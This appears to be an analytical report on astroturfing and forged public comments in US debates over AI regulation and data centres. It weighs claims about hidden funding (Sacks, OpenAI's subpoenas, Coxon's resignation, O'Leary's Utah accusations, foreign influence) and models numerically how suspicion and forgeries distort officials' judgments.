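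Everyone then looked at eight news items, each with a headline and an image, and said whether the event had really happened. Four items were real and four were AI-made fakes. People who had seen the disinformation video were more likely to call an item fake than those who had seen no video. The increase was roughly equivalent to a rise from 50% to 54%, and it was about the same for real and fake items. They were no better at telling the two apart, and all three groups did barely better than guessing.

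This is the indiscriminate kind of suspicion, but the effect was small. The analysis treated each person's eight answers as if they had come from different people, which can make a result look more certain than it is. When Tulin and colleagues instead calculated each person's overall tendency to answer "fake", the three groups did not differ significantly.

Like a typical news report, the video described the threat without explaining how to recognise a fake. Most viewers said that it scared them and that they no longer knew what to believe.

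More practical measures can have the same side effect. Tulin and colleagues cite earlier research in which about 6,100 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong saw fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation. These common measures against misinformation reduced belief in false claims but also made people more sceptical of true ones.

Fact-checks worked best in the American sample. They lowered belief in false claims by more than a third of a point on a four-point scale, and belief in true claims by about a tenth of a point at most, so people became better at telling the two apart. Tips and news coverage did not improve this ability, and in Poland one style of news coverage made it worse. When the researchers questioned the Americans again a week later, both the benefits and the side effects had disappeared.

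A specific correction therefore seems safer than a general alarm. Zerback and colleagues' experiment also suggests this, since its warnings helped only when they refuted the exact arguments that followed. For astroturfing, the equivalent would be reporting the names of the front group and its sponsor, rather than announcing that nobody can trust public comments any more.

Tulin and colleagues acknowledge that more scepticism may be appropriate where false information is common, such as during a crisis. Scepticism could also help if it led people to check what they read. But their participants had to judge each item on the spot, whereas an official who doubts a letter can telephone the sender.

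### The liar's dividend

Widespread doubt also helps people who want to dismiss true evidence, a benefit the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the liar's dividend. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the more common people believe fabrication to be, the more credibly someone can deny a genuine recording. The dividend can therefore grow even if the number of fakes stays the same.

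The same reasoning applies to letters. If an official believes that one letter in 20 is forged and can't tell which, she should be 95% confident that any given letter is genuine. If a scandal then convinces her that eight in 20 are forged, her confidence should fall to 60%, even if the true number hasn't changed. A company that faces a thousand genuine letters of protest will then find it easier to persuade her that they are astroturf.

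Proof of authenticity removes suspicion from people who have it but can increase suspicion of everyone else. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes this point about recordings: once most genuine ones carry a digital signature, people have more reason to doubt an unsigned one. Suppose that 1,000 real people and 100 forgers each send a letter to an agency, so that any letter has about a 91% chance of being genuine. If 900 of the real people then prove who they are, the unverified letters consist of 100 genuine ones and 100 forgeries. The chance that any of these is genuine falls to 50%, although the people who wrote the genuine ones have done nothing differently.

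Experiments on the liar's dividend have mostly concerned politicians caught in a scandal. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, describe an earlier American series in which people read or watched embarrassing remarks that former politicians had really made, then saw an invented response from the politician. When the evidence was a written report, politicians who falsely called it misinformation gained more support than those who apologised or did not respond. The false claim worked both when politicians said that nobody could tell what was true any more and when they blamed their opponents.

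Video was much harder to dismiss. When people had seen a politician on video, it did not help the politician to say that nobody could tell what was true. Blaming opponents helped in one experiment but not in another.

Politicians gained substantial support by falsely calling written reports misinformation. In the first American experiment, about 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read such a claim. But a later experiment found no significant difference between this claim and a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. Some of the benefit may therefore come from simply denying the story, which politicians did long before deepfakes (realistic fake recordings made with AI) existed.

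Grohmann and colleagues suspected that video had become easier to dismiss. In early 2024 they showed a German sample of 182 people, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words. They asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an invented apology or an invented claim that the clip was a deepfake.

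Compared with the apology, the false claim raised ratings of the politician's leadership by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. It also moved people almost one point towards thinking the video was manipulated, although the average for one of the two politicians stayed close to "undecided".

In an exploratory analysis, doubts about the video accounted for only about a sixth of the gain in leadership ratings. Much of the rest may be due to the apology lowering ratings by confirming that the politician was drunk. No group saw the clip without a response, so the experiment can't show whether the lie helped the politician or the apology hurt. Participants were also judging foreign politicians they did not know and could not vote for.

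All these experiments used true evidence, so they measured only how far people could be led to doubt something real. They can't show whether the same doubt would have protected people from a fake.

False claims of fakery did not lower general trust in the media in the German experiment, nor did they in the American experiments when compared with silence. A single false claim seems to discredit the evidence it targets without discrediting news in general. Repeated claims might do more, but none of these experiments tested them.

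Letters to officials are text, the kind of evidence that politicians in the American experiments found easiest to dismiss. But a politician who denies making a remark presumably knows the truth, which gives the denial some weight. A company that calls its critics fake usually has no special knowledge of who they are, so its claim should be less convincing.

### Messages that people think AI wrote

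People who have heard about AI-written letters may distrust a message because it reads like one. The Canadian experiment can't show how strong this reaction is, because participants judged whether events in the news had happened, not whether a citizen's opinion was sincere. It also doesn't settle whether knowing what AI can do is enough to make people suspicious. Participants who watched the video about the potato car called slightly more news fake than those who saw no video, but the difference could be due to chance.

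Schweitzer and colleagues came closer, finding that people took a political tweet less seriously when told that a bot had posted it. But the word "bot" suggests that no citizen holds the view. A letter drafted with AI may express what its sender thinks, so an official could reasonably discount the tweet and still count the letter.

### How far this applies to AI policy

None of these experiments concerned AI regulation. They dealt with executive pay, news images and politicians' embarrassing moments, while the 2011 experiment on astroturf websites was about global warming. An official who can't tell a front group from a real one faces the same uncertainty whether the subject is bonuses or chip exports. But the sizes of the effects can't be applied to AI, because they depend on what people already believe about the organisations involved.

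Legislators' staff also deal with the same groups repeatedly and can ask who funds them, whereas the German students had a page of text about an organisation with an invented name. That experience could protect a group the staff know well from suspicion, or it could make them more cynical if they have seen many front groups.

How much suspicion harms a genuine group probably depends most on the group's reputation. If an official is already 99% sure that a long-established charity is independent, news of a front group elsewhere should hardly change her mind. She has much less reason to be sure about a group that formed last year and whose donors she has never heard of. Several organisations campaigning on AI are that new, so a scandal involving one of them could damage trust in an honest newcomer far more than trust in an established lobby, even one that represents the industry behind the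 scandal.

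## How have claims of hidden backing been used in the dispute over AI?

Some accusations of hidden backing in the dispute over AI have held up. After Johnston connected the fake reporters at Acutus to Leading the Future, the super PAC said an outside vendor had used the site without the PAC's knowledge and no longer worked for the PAC, according to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry. Other accusers had much weaker evidence. Several cited a real donation or a real foreign account to explain away opinions that millions of people hold.

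### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued on X that Americans' distrust of AI was not organic. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of groups that warn about AI catastrophe. He alleged that the groups were funded by billionaires in effective altruism, a movement that urges donors to use evidence to do the most good they can. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on research into the groups' funding and on an opinion poll.

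The funding is well documented. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture, mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. She traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Skype's Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the exchange FTX. By her count, they have given more than $1 billion to study or reduce existential risks from AI, such as human extinction. Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave by far the most. Weiss-Blatt concludes that the movement is "top down" rather than grassroots.

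Some of Open Philanthropy's money paid for technical research, including at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the $1 billion was not simply a publicity budget. A few donors can also fund many groups without directing what they say. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a newsletter on effective altruism, told Roytburg that the groups are "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggest. Open Philanthropy replied that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the risks.

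Sacks's evidence that the money changed public opinion was much weaker. He cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and he attributed the gap to "propaganda money". But the two countries differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth, so the poll can't show how much of the gap, if any, came from donations. Better evidence would be a fall in Americans' trust that tracked the groups' spending, or a difference between people who had seen the groups' message and similar people who had not. A 44-point gap would also be extraordinarily large for paid persuasion, since researchers have measured only tiny effects from targeted political adverts.

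Americans' worries don't match the donors' message very well either. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, describes a study in which voters cared more about job losses and deepfakes than about catastrophic risks. Adelstein makes the same point. If the donors had created most of the distrust, the public would probably fear what the donors fear. The groups may still have added to general unease, but Sacks claimed far more than that.

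A month earlier, Sacks had accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning that it was frightening people into passing laws that would burden smaller competitors with paperwork. He was alleging a hidden motive rather than hidden backing, since Anthropic was arguing in its own name. The accusation fits badly with Anthropic's recent endorsement of SB 53, a California bill whose safety reporting requirements apply to large AI companies. Zeff adds that a sophisticated strategy would probably not have antagonized the federal government. Anthropic could have had commercial reasons as well as sincere ones, but Sacks offered no evidence that its stated reasons were insincere.

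That week, many leaders of AI safety nonprofits would talk to Zeff only anonymously because they feared retaliation against their groups. Sacks's posts were part of the reason, and so were the legal demands OpenAI was sending such groups.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Elon Musk had sued OpenAI, arguing that it had strayed from its nonprofit mission. As part of the case, OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal orders to hand over documents or testify, to nonprofits that had criticised it. According to Zeff, NBC News reported in October 2025 that Encode and six others had received subpoenas. OpenAI wanted their communications about Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. It also asked Encode for communications about the group's support for SB 53.

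Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave the company's reasons on X. After Musk sued OpenAI, several organisations also objected to its plan to restructure, and Encode filed a brief supporting Musk's case. Kwon said this raised questions about "who was funding them and whether there was any coordination".

These facts are a reason to ask about hidden backing, but they are very weak evidence of it. Groups that work on the same subject often object to the same decision at the same time, even when no one coordinates them. Encode had filed its brief under its own name, so the court already knew which side Encode was on. OpenAI could reasonably ask whether Musk had paid for the brief. OpenAI's request about SB 53 is harder to connect with his lawsuit, and the company had lobbied against that bill.

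Zeff reports no evidence that Musk or Zuckerberg had backed any of the groups. The safety groups he spoke to saw the subpoenas as an attempt to intimidate critics. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which was not subpoenaed, said OpenAI seemed convinced its critics were part of a conspiracy led by Musk. He pointed out that many of those critics also criticise the safety record of xAI, Musk's AI company. This makes it less likely that Musk controls the whole movement, though he could still have funded one or two groups.

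Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, was also uneasy, writing that "this doesn't seem great" and acknowledging that he might be risking his career by saying so.

Whatever OpenAI intended, a subpoena burdens its recipient more than an accusation on social media. A small nonprofit has to search its records and probably hire a lawyer, even if it has nothing to hide. Other groups may then decide that criticising the company isn't worth the trouble.

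### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that the two companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the thread had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI, the best-known earlier one of this kind.

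The thread's success soon led people to suspect that it was staged. Obsolete replied that no astroturf campaign could get more than 100 million views on X in a day, or the AI industry would have a much better image. This is a fair reply to the claim that bots produced the whole response. But a planned announcement can attract a large, genuine audience, so the view count doesn't settle whether Coxon had help, and it is also a poor measure of how many people agreed with the thread.

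On 24 September, the media company Pirate Wires made a more specific claim. Its post on X, which survives in a copy titled *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (2026), cites unnamed sources who said that a public relations firm called DEY. was booking Coxon's interviews. The firm represents many prominent people in AI safety. One source, said to have direct knowledge, claimed that DEY. had also booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares, a well-known advocate of AI safety, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. Pirate Wires also reported that Coxon had insisted he was not working with any outside organisation.

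Coxon's denial could have been true when he made it if he hired the firm after journalists began calling him. Pirate Wires' post does not date either the denial or the bookings for Coxon. The claim about Soares is more serious, though it depends on one anonymous source. If it is right, somebody told the firm about the resignation beforehand, which would suggest a coordinated launch and make Coxon's denial misleading if he knew about it.

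Even if everything Pirate Wires reported is true, it is weak evidence about whether Coxon meant what he wrote. Anyone whose post reaches that many people will get more interview requests than they can handle, and a sincere person has as much reason to want help as an insincere one. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the resignation was a performance, and suppose that 80% of performers and 60% of sincere people in Coxon's position would use a public relations firm. Learning that he used one should raise the reader's estimate only to about 13%.

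Other facts are better evidence about his sincerity. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic by leaving. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that his stock options would have vested two months later. A secret backer could have compensated him, but nobody has produced evidence of one.

People with a reason to contradict Coxon also mostly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, though he also published a plan to keep building. Their agreement doesn't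 prove that the danger is as great as they think, but it does show that Coxon didn't need a publicist to invent his account of what people at these companies believe.

Audiences would still want to know who paid DEY. and whether it helped write the thread. If a safety group paid and Coxon concealed that, viewers of his interviews would have had good reason to feel misled. Even then, he would be a real person speaking under his own name about his former job, unlike the sock puppets that defended Nvidia.

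### Kevin O'Leary and the Utah protesters

The accusations about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, targeted people with far less power. Kevin O'Leary, an investor known from the television show *Shark Tank*, is backing the Stratos Project, a data centre complex planned for 40,000 acres of Box Elder County, Utah. On 4 May 2026, a crowd of protesters shouted "Shame!" at the county commissioners, who left the room and approved the project by a virtual vote.

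O'Leary soon claimed that more than 90% of the protesters had been paid and bussed in, some from other states. He offered no evidence, and the Salt Lake Tribune's reporting disputed the claim, according to Fortune (2026). On 11 May he told Fox viewers that his team had studied internet addresses and found "two cells" in Utah working for the Chinese Communist Party. He named Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit, and Elevate Strategies, a consultancy that helps Democratic candidates, along with several people connected to them. He said "There's no question about it" in one of at least ten media appearances cited in a later lawsuit, according to *Kevin O’Leary claimed opposition to his Utah data center was fueled* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

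Reporters found that the evidence did not support O'Leary's claim of "hundreds of millions of dollars" in foreign money. His firm referred the Washington Post to a website about the groups' tax filings, but Halper's *Amid Data Center Protests, a Billionaire and the Trump Administration* reports that the foreign-linked donations that could have helped the campaign came to tens of thousands of dollars. The website also listed a $460,000 donation, which had gone to a Senate candidate's campaign in 2022. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), an NPR report, found that Alliance for a Better Utah had revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, much the same as in every year of the past decade. Millions from abroad would have raised that figure, although money that arrived in 2026 would not yet appear in those filings.

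The groups denied any link to China. "Nobody pays us to make any content, let alone any foreign government," said Gabrielle Finlayson of Elevate. The Alliance mocked the accusation with a hammer and sickle in a fundraising video. Both groups had opposed the project openly. They had criticised it online under their own names, and the Alliance had gone to court on behalf of local residents.

On 25 June O'Leary wrote on Instagram that he had "no evidence" that China funded the groups or the people he had named. Their lawyers say he did so only after receiving a legal demand. The next day the Fox Business presenter Maria Bartiromo read out a correction and said the network knew of no such evidence either (Media Matters, 2026).

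In July the two groups, along with Finlayson and the Alliance's founder, Josh Kanter, sued O'Leary and Fox News for defamation. O'Leary's lawyer called the suit a "cash grab". By September O'Leary was arguing that no "reasonable viewer" would have taken his claims as fact, according to Banta (2026), in *Kevin O’Leary argues no ‘reasonable viewer’ took his Chinese influence claims*. That defence is odd, because he had called his evidence "irrefutable". At least one viewer, a Utah senator, had believed the claim and shared it, and said "I was duped" when apologising in June.

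Taylor Knuth, a former director of the Alliance, filed his own suit in October. He says he had left the group before O'Leary named him, and that his part in the dispute was a few social media posts and personal messages. He was looking for work at the time, and he claims his job leads dried up because of the accusation, according to KSL's *Another Utahn sues Kevin O'Leary, Fox News over defamation claims*. No court has tested his claims yet, but the case illustrates how an accusation on national television can hurt someone who was barely involved.

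The accusations did not save the original plan. O'Leary halved the site to 20,000 acres and limited development to half of that. The president of the state senate, a leading supporter of the project, lost re-election, as did two of the commissioners who had voted for it. Local anger is enough to explain these results, and it is impossible to say whether the talk of Chinese cells made that anger worse.

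### How much foreign influence was there?

Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, also suspected foreign influence, saying that some of the opposition to data centres was "foreign-sourced dark money". Several think tanks aligned with the technology or energy industries published similar claims. Most cited grants to American environmental groups from donors with foreign connections, but these groups typically spend only a fraction of their resources on data centres. According to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026), industry groups said they had catalogued waves of hostile posts from abroad but admitted they could not say precisely how many came from China or its proxies.

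Some covert activity was real. In June, OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts, probably run by a private Chinese firm for provincial governments, that had used ChatGPT to write posts against data centres while posing as Americans. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, said the debate "existed already" and that he saw no sign the operation had affected it. OpenAI needs data centres, so it had no obvious reason to play down a Chinese campaign against them.

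X made a larger disclosure in August, when it identified 200,000 accounts that it suspected of belonging to Chinese influence operations. Only about 200, or one in a thousand, were posting about AI and energy in a way that X thought could manipulate the debate. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) covered the disclosure, but its headline is far stronger than 200 accounts can justify.

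The most detailed case comes from Alethea, a company that tracks online threats for corporate clients. Alethea's *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) covers January to June and describes three kinds of activity:

- **State media.** Russian, Chinese and Iranian outlets mentioned data centres about 700 times, or roughly four times a day.
- **Covert operations.** A Russian operation called Storm-1516 published fabricated stories on imitations of technology news sites, including one that predicted an earthquake at a data centre. Rybar, a pro-Kremlin channel on Telegram, presented American data centres as a burden on ordinary people.
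- **Mass-produced AI content.** Anonymous Facebook pages with names such as "Life in Oklahoma" posted AI-made pictures attacking data centres. People in Bangladesh ran the pages.

Alethea accepts that the American opposition is real and that foreign states did not create the grievance. But it warns that such activity, "left unchecked", leads to stalled permits, radicalised opponents and projects too unpopular to finish. Its original analysis ends by offering to monitor these threats for companies that feel exposed to them, so Alethea gains if readers take the danger seriously.

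In *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, Grayson Richards (2026) argues that this evidence can't support the warnings. He found that nearly all of Alethea's examples translated or reposted the work of American journalists and researchers, often for audiences outside the United States. For instance, pro-Russian accounts shared thermal images of data centres that came from the American broadcaster PBS. He thinks that grouping such material with fabricated stories makes ordinary criticism look suspect. Alethea replied that foreign actors often don't fabricate material because they don't need to. It added, "The analysis does not attempt to measure impact."

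That reply concedes Richards's main point, since a list of posts can't show that any permit stalled because of them. Some of the most alarming examples had little to do with American opinion. The data centre that Storm-1516 lied about is in Armenia, and some of the Chinese articles were meant for readers in China.

Richards is less convincing when he judges the material mainly by whether it is true, because astroturfing can be entirely truthful. Sorting Alethea's evidence by who is speaking divides it differently. A China Daily article about American electricity bills is open propaganda from a known source, while the Chinese accounts that OpenAI banned were astroturfing.

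The Bangladeshi pages are harder to classify because their owners pose as locals but may have no political sponsor. 404 Media treats hundreds of such pages as spam and suggests that their subjects reflect what Americans already care about. If so, the pages follow public anger for profit rather than cause it.

Alethea's analysts write that a single AI-narrated video is unlikely to move opinion but that a hundred shown in the same postcode can. They give no measurement to support this, and repetition did not change overall belief in Dash and colleagues' experiment. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, whose group tracks foreign influence campaigns, told NPR, "We haven't found much." He could not rule out secret payments to influencers, but thought China had no need to make them.

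### What voters did

Surveys had already found wide opposition to AI data centres. In a March 2026 Gallup poll, 71% of Americans said they would oppose one where they live, including 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans (Roth, 2026, *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms*). Only 53% would oppose a nuclear power station.

Elections are better evidence of public opinion than comments because fake accounts and protesters bussed in from other states can't vote. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that on 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 of the results favoured limiting them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota,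 where voters rejected a requirement to review certain developments.

*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that more than half of the measures were in Ohio, where small cities such as Urbana and Piqua chose outright bans. Illinois had seven, some of them only advisory.

Such measures probably reach the ballot mostly where residents are already angry, so the 40 results don't mean that 98% of American communities would vote the same way. It's also impossible to tell from votes where people got their opinions, and some of these voters may have seen a foreign post. But crediting China with the outcome means believing that a few hundred accounts with little traction won majorities in 40 separate places, and that local concerns about electricity bills, water and noise did not.

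Halper describes how Kyle Schmidt, who has voted for Trump three times, organised his neighbours against a Google data centre near Tulsa, Oklahoma. They funded their lawsuit almost entirely with small donations, raised by knocking on doors and holding a barbecue in a car park. Their only large donor was the Oklahoma Farm Bureau, which gave $15,000.

### Which claims hold up

Accusations of hidden backing often combine a claim about who gave money or posted messages with a claim about what effect that had, and the evidence for the two claims can be very different.

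| Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A few donors fund much of the AI safety movement | Supported | Weiss-Blatt traced the money to named donors |
| Those donors explain Americans' distrust of AI | Unsupported | Sacks's poll compares two countries and can't identify a cause |
| Musk or Zuckerberg was behind OpenAI's nonprofit critics | Unsupported | OpenAI cited only shared objections and a public court filing |
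| A public relations firm booked Coxon's interviews | Partly supported | One outlet reported it from unnamed sources |
| Coxon did not mean what he said | Unsupported | He gave up equity, and senior colleagues agreed with him |
| China funded the Utah groups | Unsupported | O'Leary said he had no evidence |
| Foreign states and covert accounts have joined the data centre debate | Supported | OpenAI, X and Alethea each found examples |
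| Foreign activity has strengthened the opposition | Partly supported | The activity is real, but nobody has measured its effect |
| Foreign activity created the opposition | Unsupported | Polls, local campaigns and 40 votes all suggest otherwise |

An unsupported claim may still be true. Nobody outside the seven nonprofits and their donors can be sure that Musk gave none of them money, so OpenAI's suspicion could in principle turn out to be right about one of them. But there is strong evidence against the idea that foreign accounts created the opposition to data centres.

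The Utah lawsuits may resolve more than the others, because each side may have to share its records with the other. O'Leary's lawyer says he looks forward to examining the groups' funding. If the case goes ahead, the groups will also be able to ask what O'Leary's team found when it studied those internet addresses.

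## How could forged support and suspicion distort decisions on AI regulation?

An official deciding on an AI rule has to judge what is true and what people want, and covert advocacy can interfere with both. Forged letters can make a view look more popular than it is, and suspicion can lead officials to give an honest expert too little weight. Nobody has measured either effect on an AI law. Simple hypothetical cases can show how large the errors could be, and research on how officials treat their mail gives some idea of whether officials would make those errors.

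### Arguments and testimony

Suppose an expert tells a legislator that the safety tests required by an AI bill would catch most dangerous models. If she publishes her methods and results, she has given an argument that other researchers can check by repeating the tests, and their results won't depend on who paid her. If she only says that the tests work in her experience, she is giving testimony. Its weight depends on her knowledge and honesty, so a hidden payment matters a great deal.

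Philosophers call an attack on the speaker an ad hominem argument. In *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, Walton (2010) points out that such arguments are often reasonable, as when a lawyer questions a witness's honesty, though many people think of them as fallacies. He suggests asking how good the evidence for the accusation is, whether the speaker's case depends on her credibility, and whether the critic concludes that her word deserves less weight or that her claim is false. In one of his examples, a parent who smokes tells a child that smoking is unhealthy. The child can fairly doubt the parent's sincerity but would be wrong to dismiss the medical evidence.

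In *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, Krabbe and Walton (1993) discuss a case closer to lobbying, in which Wilma argues that reports about acid rain are exaggerated and Bob points out that she is a director of a coal company. Krabbe and Walton think Bob's point is useful, especially if Wilma had kept quiet about her job. But it is only a challenge, which she might answer by citing an independent investigation. Someone in her position is open to attack whatever she says, because if she had argued that acid rain was a serious problem, a critic could have called her a hypocrite for working for a coal company.

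AI companies can also be accused of self-interest whichever side they take. When Anthropic supported regulation, Sacks accused it of trying to burden smaller competitors. If it had opposed regulation, critics could have said it was protecting its profits. Both accusations are reasons to check Anthropic's arguments, but neither shows the arguments are wrong.

The most extreme accusation of shilling is that nothing the accused person says can be trusted. *Poisoning the Well* (Walton, 2006) treats this as a tactic for silencing an opponent. A legislator who decided that every AI safety group spoke for its donors, or that every sceptic of AI risk spoke for the industry, would stop listening to one side. Knowing that such an attack is irrelevant may not protect her, because, as Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony*, unconscious bias can still make it seem effective.

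### The cost of doubting an honest expert

Suspicion can lead legislators to disregard useful evidence from honest experts. Suppose an honest expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and a legislator starts out thinking that a claim about an AI bill is as likely to be true as false. Out of 1,000 such claims, the expert would endorse 400 of the 500 true ones and 100 of the 500 false ones. Her endorsement should therefore raise the legislator's confidence in the claim from 50% to 80%.

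A paid expert endorses whatever the sponsor wants. If there is some chance that a sponsor has paid her to endorse the claim, her endorsement is weaker evidence:

| Chance that a sponsor has paid her | True claims endorsed, out of 500 | False claims endorsed, out of 500 | Confidence after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 5% | 405 | 120 | 77% |
| 50% | 450 | 300 | 60% |

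If the real chance that the expert took money is 5% but the legislator thinks it is 50%, her excess suspicion will leave her 60% confident when she should be 77% confident. She would need endorsements from three such experts to reach 77%, even if the experts made their mistakes and took money independently of one another.

The damage can be greater when suspicion falls on only one side. Suppose a second expert, whom everyone knows to be honest, says the claim is false. If the legislator thinks there is a 5% chance that the first expert is paid, the two opinions nearly cancel out, and her confidence in the claim should be about 46%. If she puts the chance at 50%, her confidence should drop to 27%. An accusation against one expert can therefore turn a nearly even dispute into a fairly clear one without any new evidence about the bill.

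These percentages are invented, because nobody knows what share of experts who speak on AI policy take hidden payments. Too much trust causes the opposite error. If the real chance of payment were 50% and the legislator assumed 5%, she would be 77% confident in a claim when she should be only 60% confident.

### Counting letters

Letters are testimony too, since each one is evidence that its sender holds a view. Suppose an official receives 26,000 letters about a proposed AI rule. Real people wrote 10,000 letters for the rule and 4,000 against it, and a sponsor forged another 12,000 against it using the names of people who knew nothing about them. What the official concludes depends on what she does with the pile:

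| What the official does | Letters for | Letters against | What she concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts everything | 10,000 | 16,000 | 62% of writers oppose the rule |
| Discards everything | 0 | 0 | Nothing, and 14,000 real people go unheard |
| Discards every letter against the rule | 10,000 | 0 | Nobody opposes the rule, and 4,000 real people go unheard |
| Removes only the forgeries | 10,000 | 4,000 | 71% of writers support the rule |

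She can't remove only the forged letters without knowing which they are, but she could estimate how many there are. She might pick 400 of the letters against the rule at random and ask the people named on them whether they had sent them. If everyone answered honestly, about 100 would say yes. That is a quarter of the sample, so she would estimate that roughly 4,000 of the 16,000 letters came from real opponents, with a margin of error of about 700. The same check on the letters supporting the rule would confirm the 10,000 supporters.

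This works only if enough people reply, and just five of the 172 people contacted in the South Coast case did. The estimate also depends on who replies. Suppose that 10% of real senders reply, but only 2% of the people whose names the sponsor stole. She would hear from ten people who had sent their letters and six who had not, and would estimate that there were 10,000 real opponents, as many as there were supporters. If the two reply rates were reversed, the same letters would lead her to estimate only 1,000 opponents, a tenth of the number of supporters.

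If 80% of people on both sides replied, the result would be much more reliable. Even if she treated every silent supporter as forged and every silent opponent as real, she would still find about 8,000 supporters and 6,400 opponents. But a sponsor who invented people and controlled their email addresses could confirm the forgeries.

Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* points out that people who comment on rules are not a representative sample of the population, so even a perfect check for forged letters would show only what the real letter writers think.

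### How agencies treat mass comments

American agencies say they don't treat comments as votes, which should limit the harm from forgeries. In response to several letter campaigns, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau wrote that a rough count of each side "may provide insight as to public interest in a topic", but that it had to decide on the facts and the law. *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), which contains the Administrative Conference of the United States' guidance on mass comments, takes no position on how much weight the number of comments deserves.

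Research on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) mostly supports what agencies say. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes a study that compared 720 mass comment campaigns with 417 comments from companies and other organisations, on rules proposed between 2012 and 2016. The EPA acknowledged about four-fifths of each, but it referred to each organisation's comment 14 times on average, compared with three times for each campaign. Its changes to the rules matched organisations' requests 42% of the time and campaigns' requests 26% of the time.

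The difference may have little to do with how the EPA views campaigns, since organisations sent longer comments with more data and the two groups often wanted different things. In *Policy Influence*, a dissertation chapter that also quotes the bureau's statement, Devin Judge-Lord objects to the comparison itself. The Sierra Club's lawyers may write a technical comment while its digital team collects form letters meant to give the lawyers more influence. Judge-Lord therefore examined whether whole coalitions got the rule they wanted. He found little evidence that letter campaigns directly made coalitions more successful, though groups may decide when to campaign based on their chances of winning, which could hide an effect.

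He did find that members of Congress were more likely to get involved in a rule when groups ran a campaign about it, and that coalitions with more legislators on their side were more successful. Forged letters might therefore influence an agency indirectly, by first convincing a legislator that voters care, but his study did not test forged letters.

If other agencies behave like the EPA, neither 12,000 forged letters nor 10,000 genuine ones would have much direct effect on a decision about an AI rule. The people who sent the genuine letters would lose most from this. Judge-Lord found that public interest groups run most campaigns, while legislators more often side with coalitions led by business. In the EPA data, environmental groups sponsored 411 campaigns and industry sponsored 198.

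### Who is heard when letters are ignored?

Companies can also reach an agency by meeting its officials. Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, studied how the US Federal Reserve wrote banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis. He measured how companies' share prices moved in the hours after the Fed announced a rule. Shares in companies that had met Fed officials or submitted comments did better than expected. When he compared these companies with their most similar competitors, only meetings were associated with a gain.

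This suggests that private access is valuable, but it doesn't show that meetings become more influential when an agency ignores its mail. That is plausible, though, because an official who discards 26,000 letters about an AI rule still has to learn from somebody how the rule would work, and large AI companies can usually afford to send people to explain it.

Brookings warns that AI could make this problem worse. If agencies can no longer tell valid comments from malicious ones, they may assume that any comment could be fake and discount them all. This is a prediction, and US law limits how far it could go because agencies can't simply dismiss every comment. AI-written comments containing invented evidence could also mislead agencies in a way that form letters can't. Agency staff usually check such evidence, which takes time.

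An agency could also meet its legal duties without really considering what people wrote. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warns that officials could tell the software that sorts comments to ignore any that mention race or gender. Aida, in *Ticking the Boxes*, imagines an agency telling a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments". A model probably wouldn't begin to doubt the rule while writing, as an employee might. If many people believed that most comments were fake, officials could defend such shortcuts more easily.

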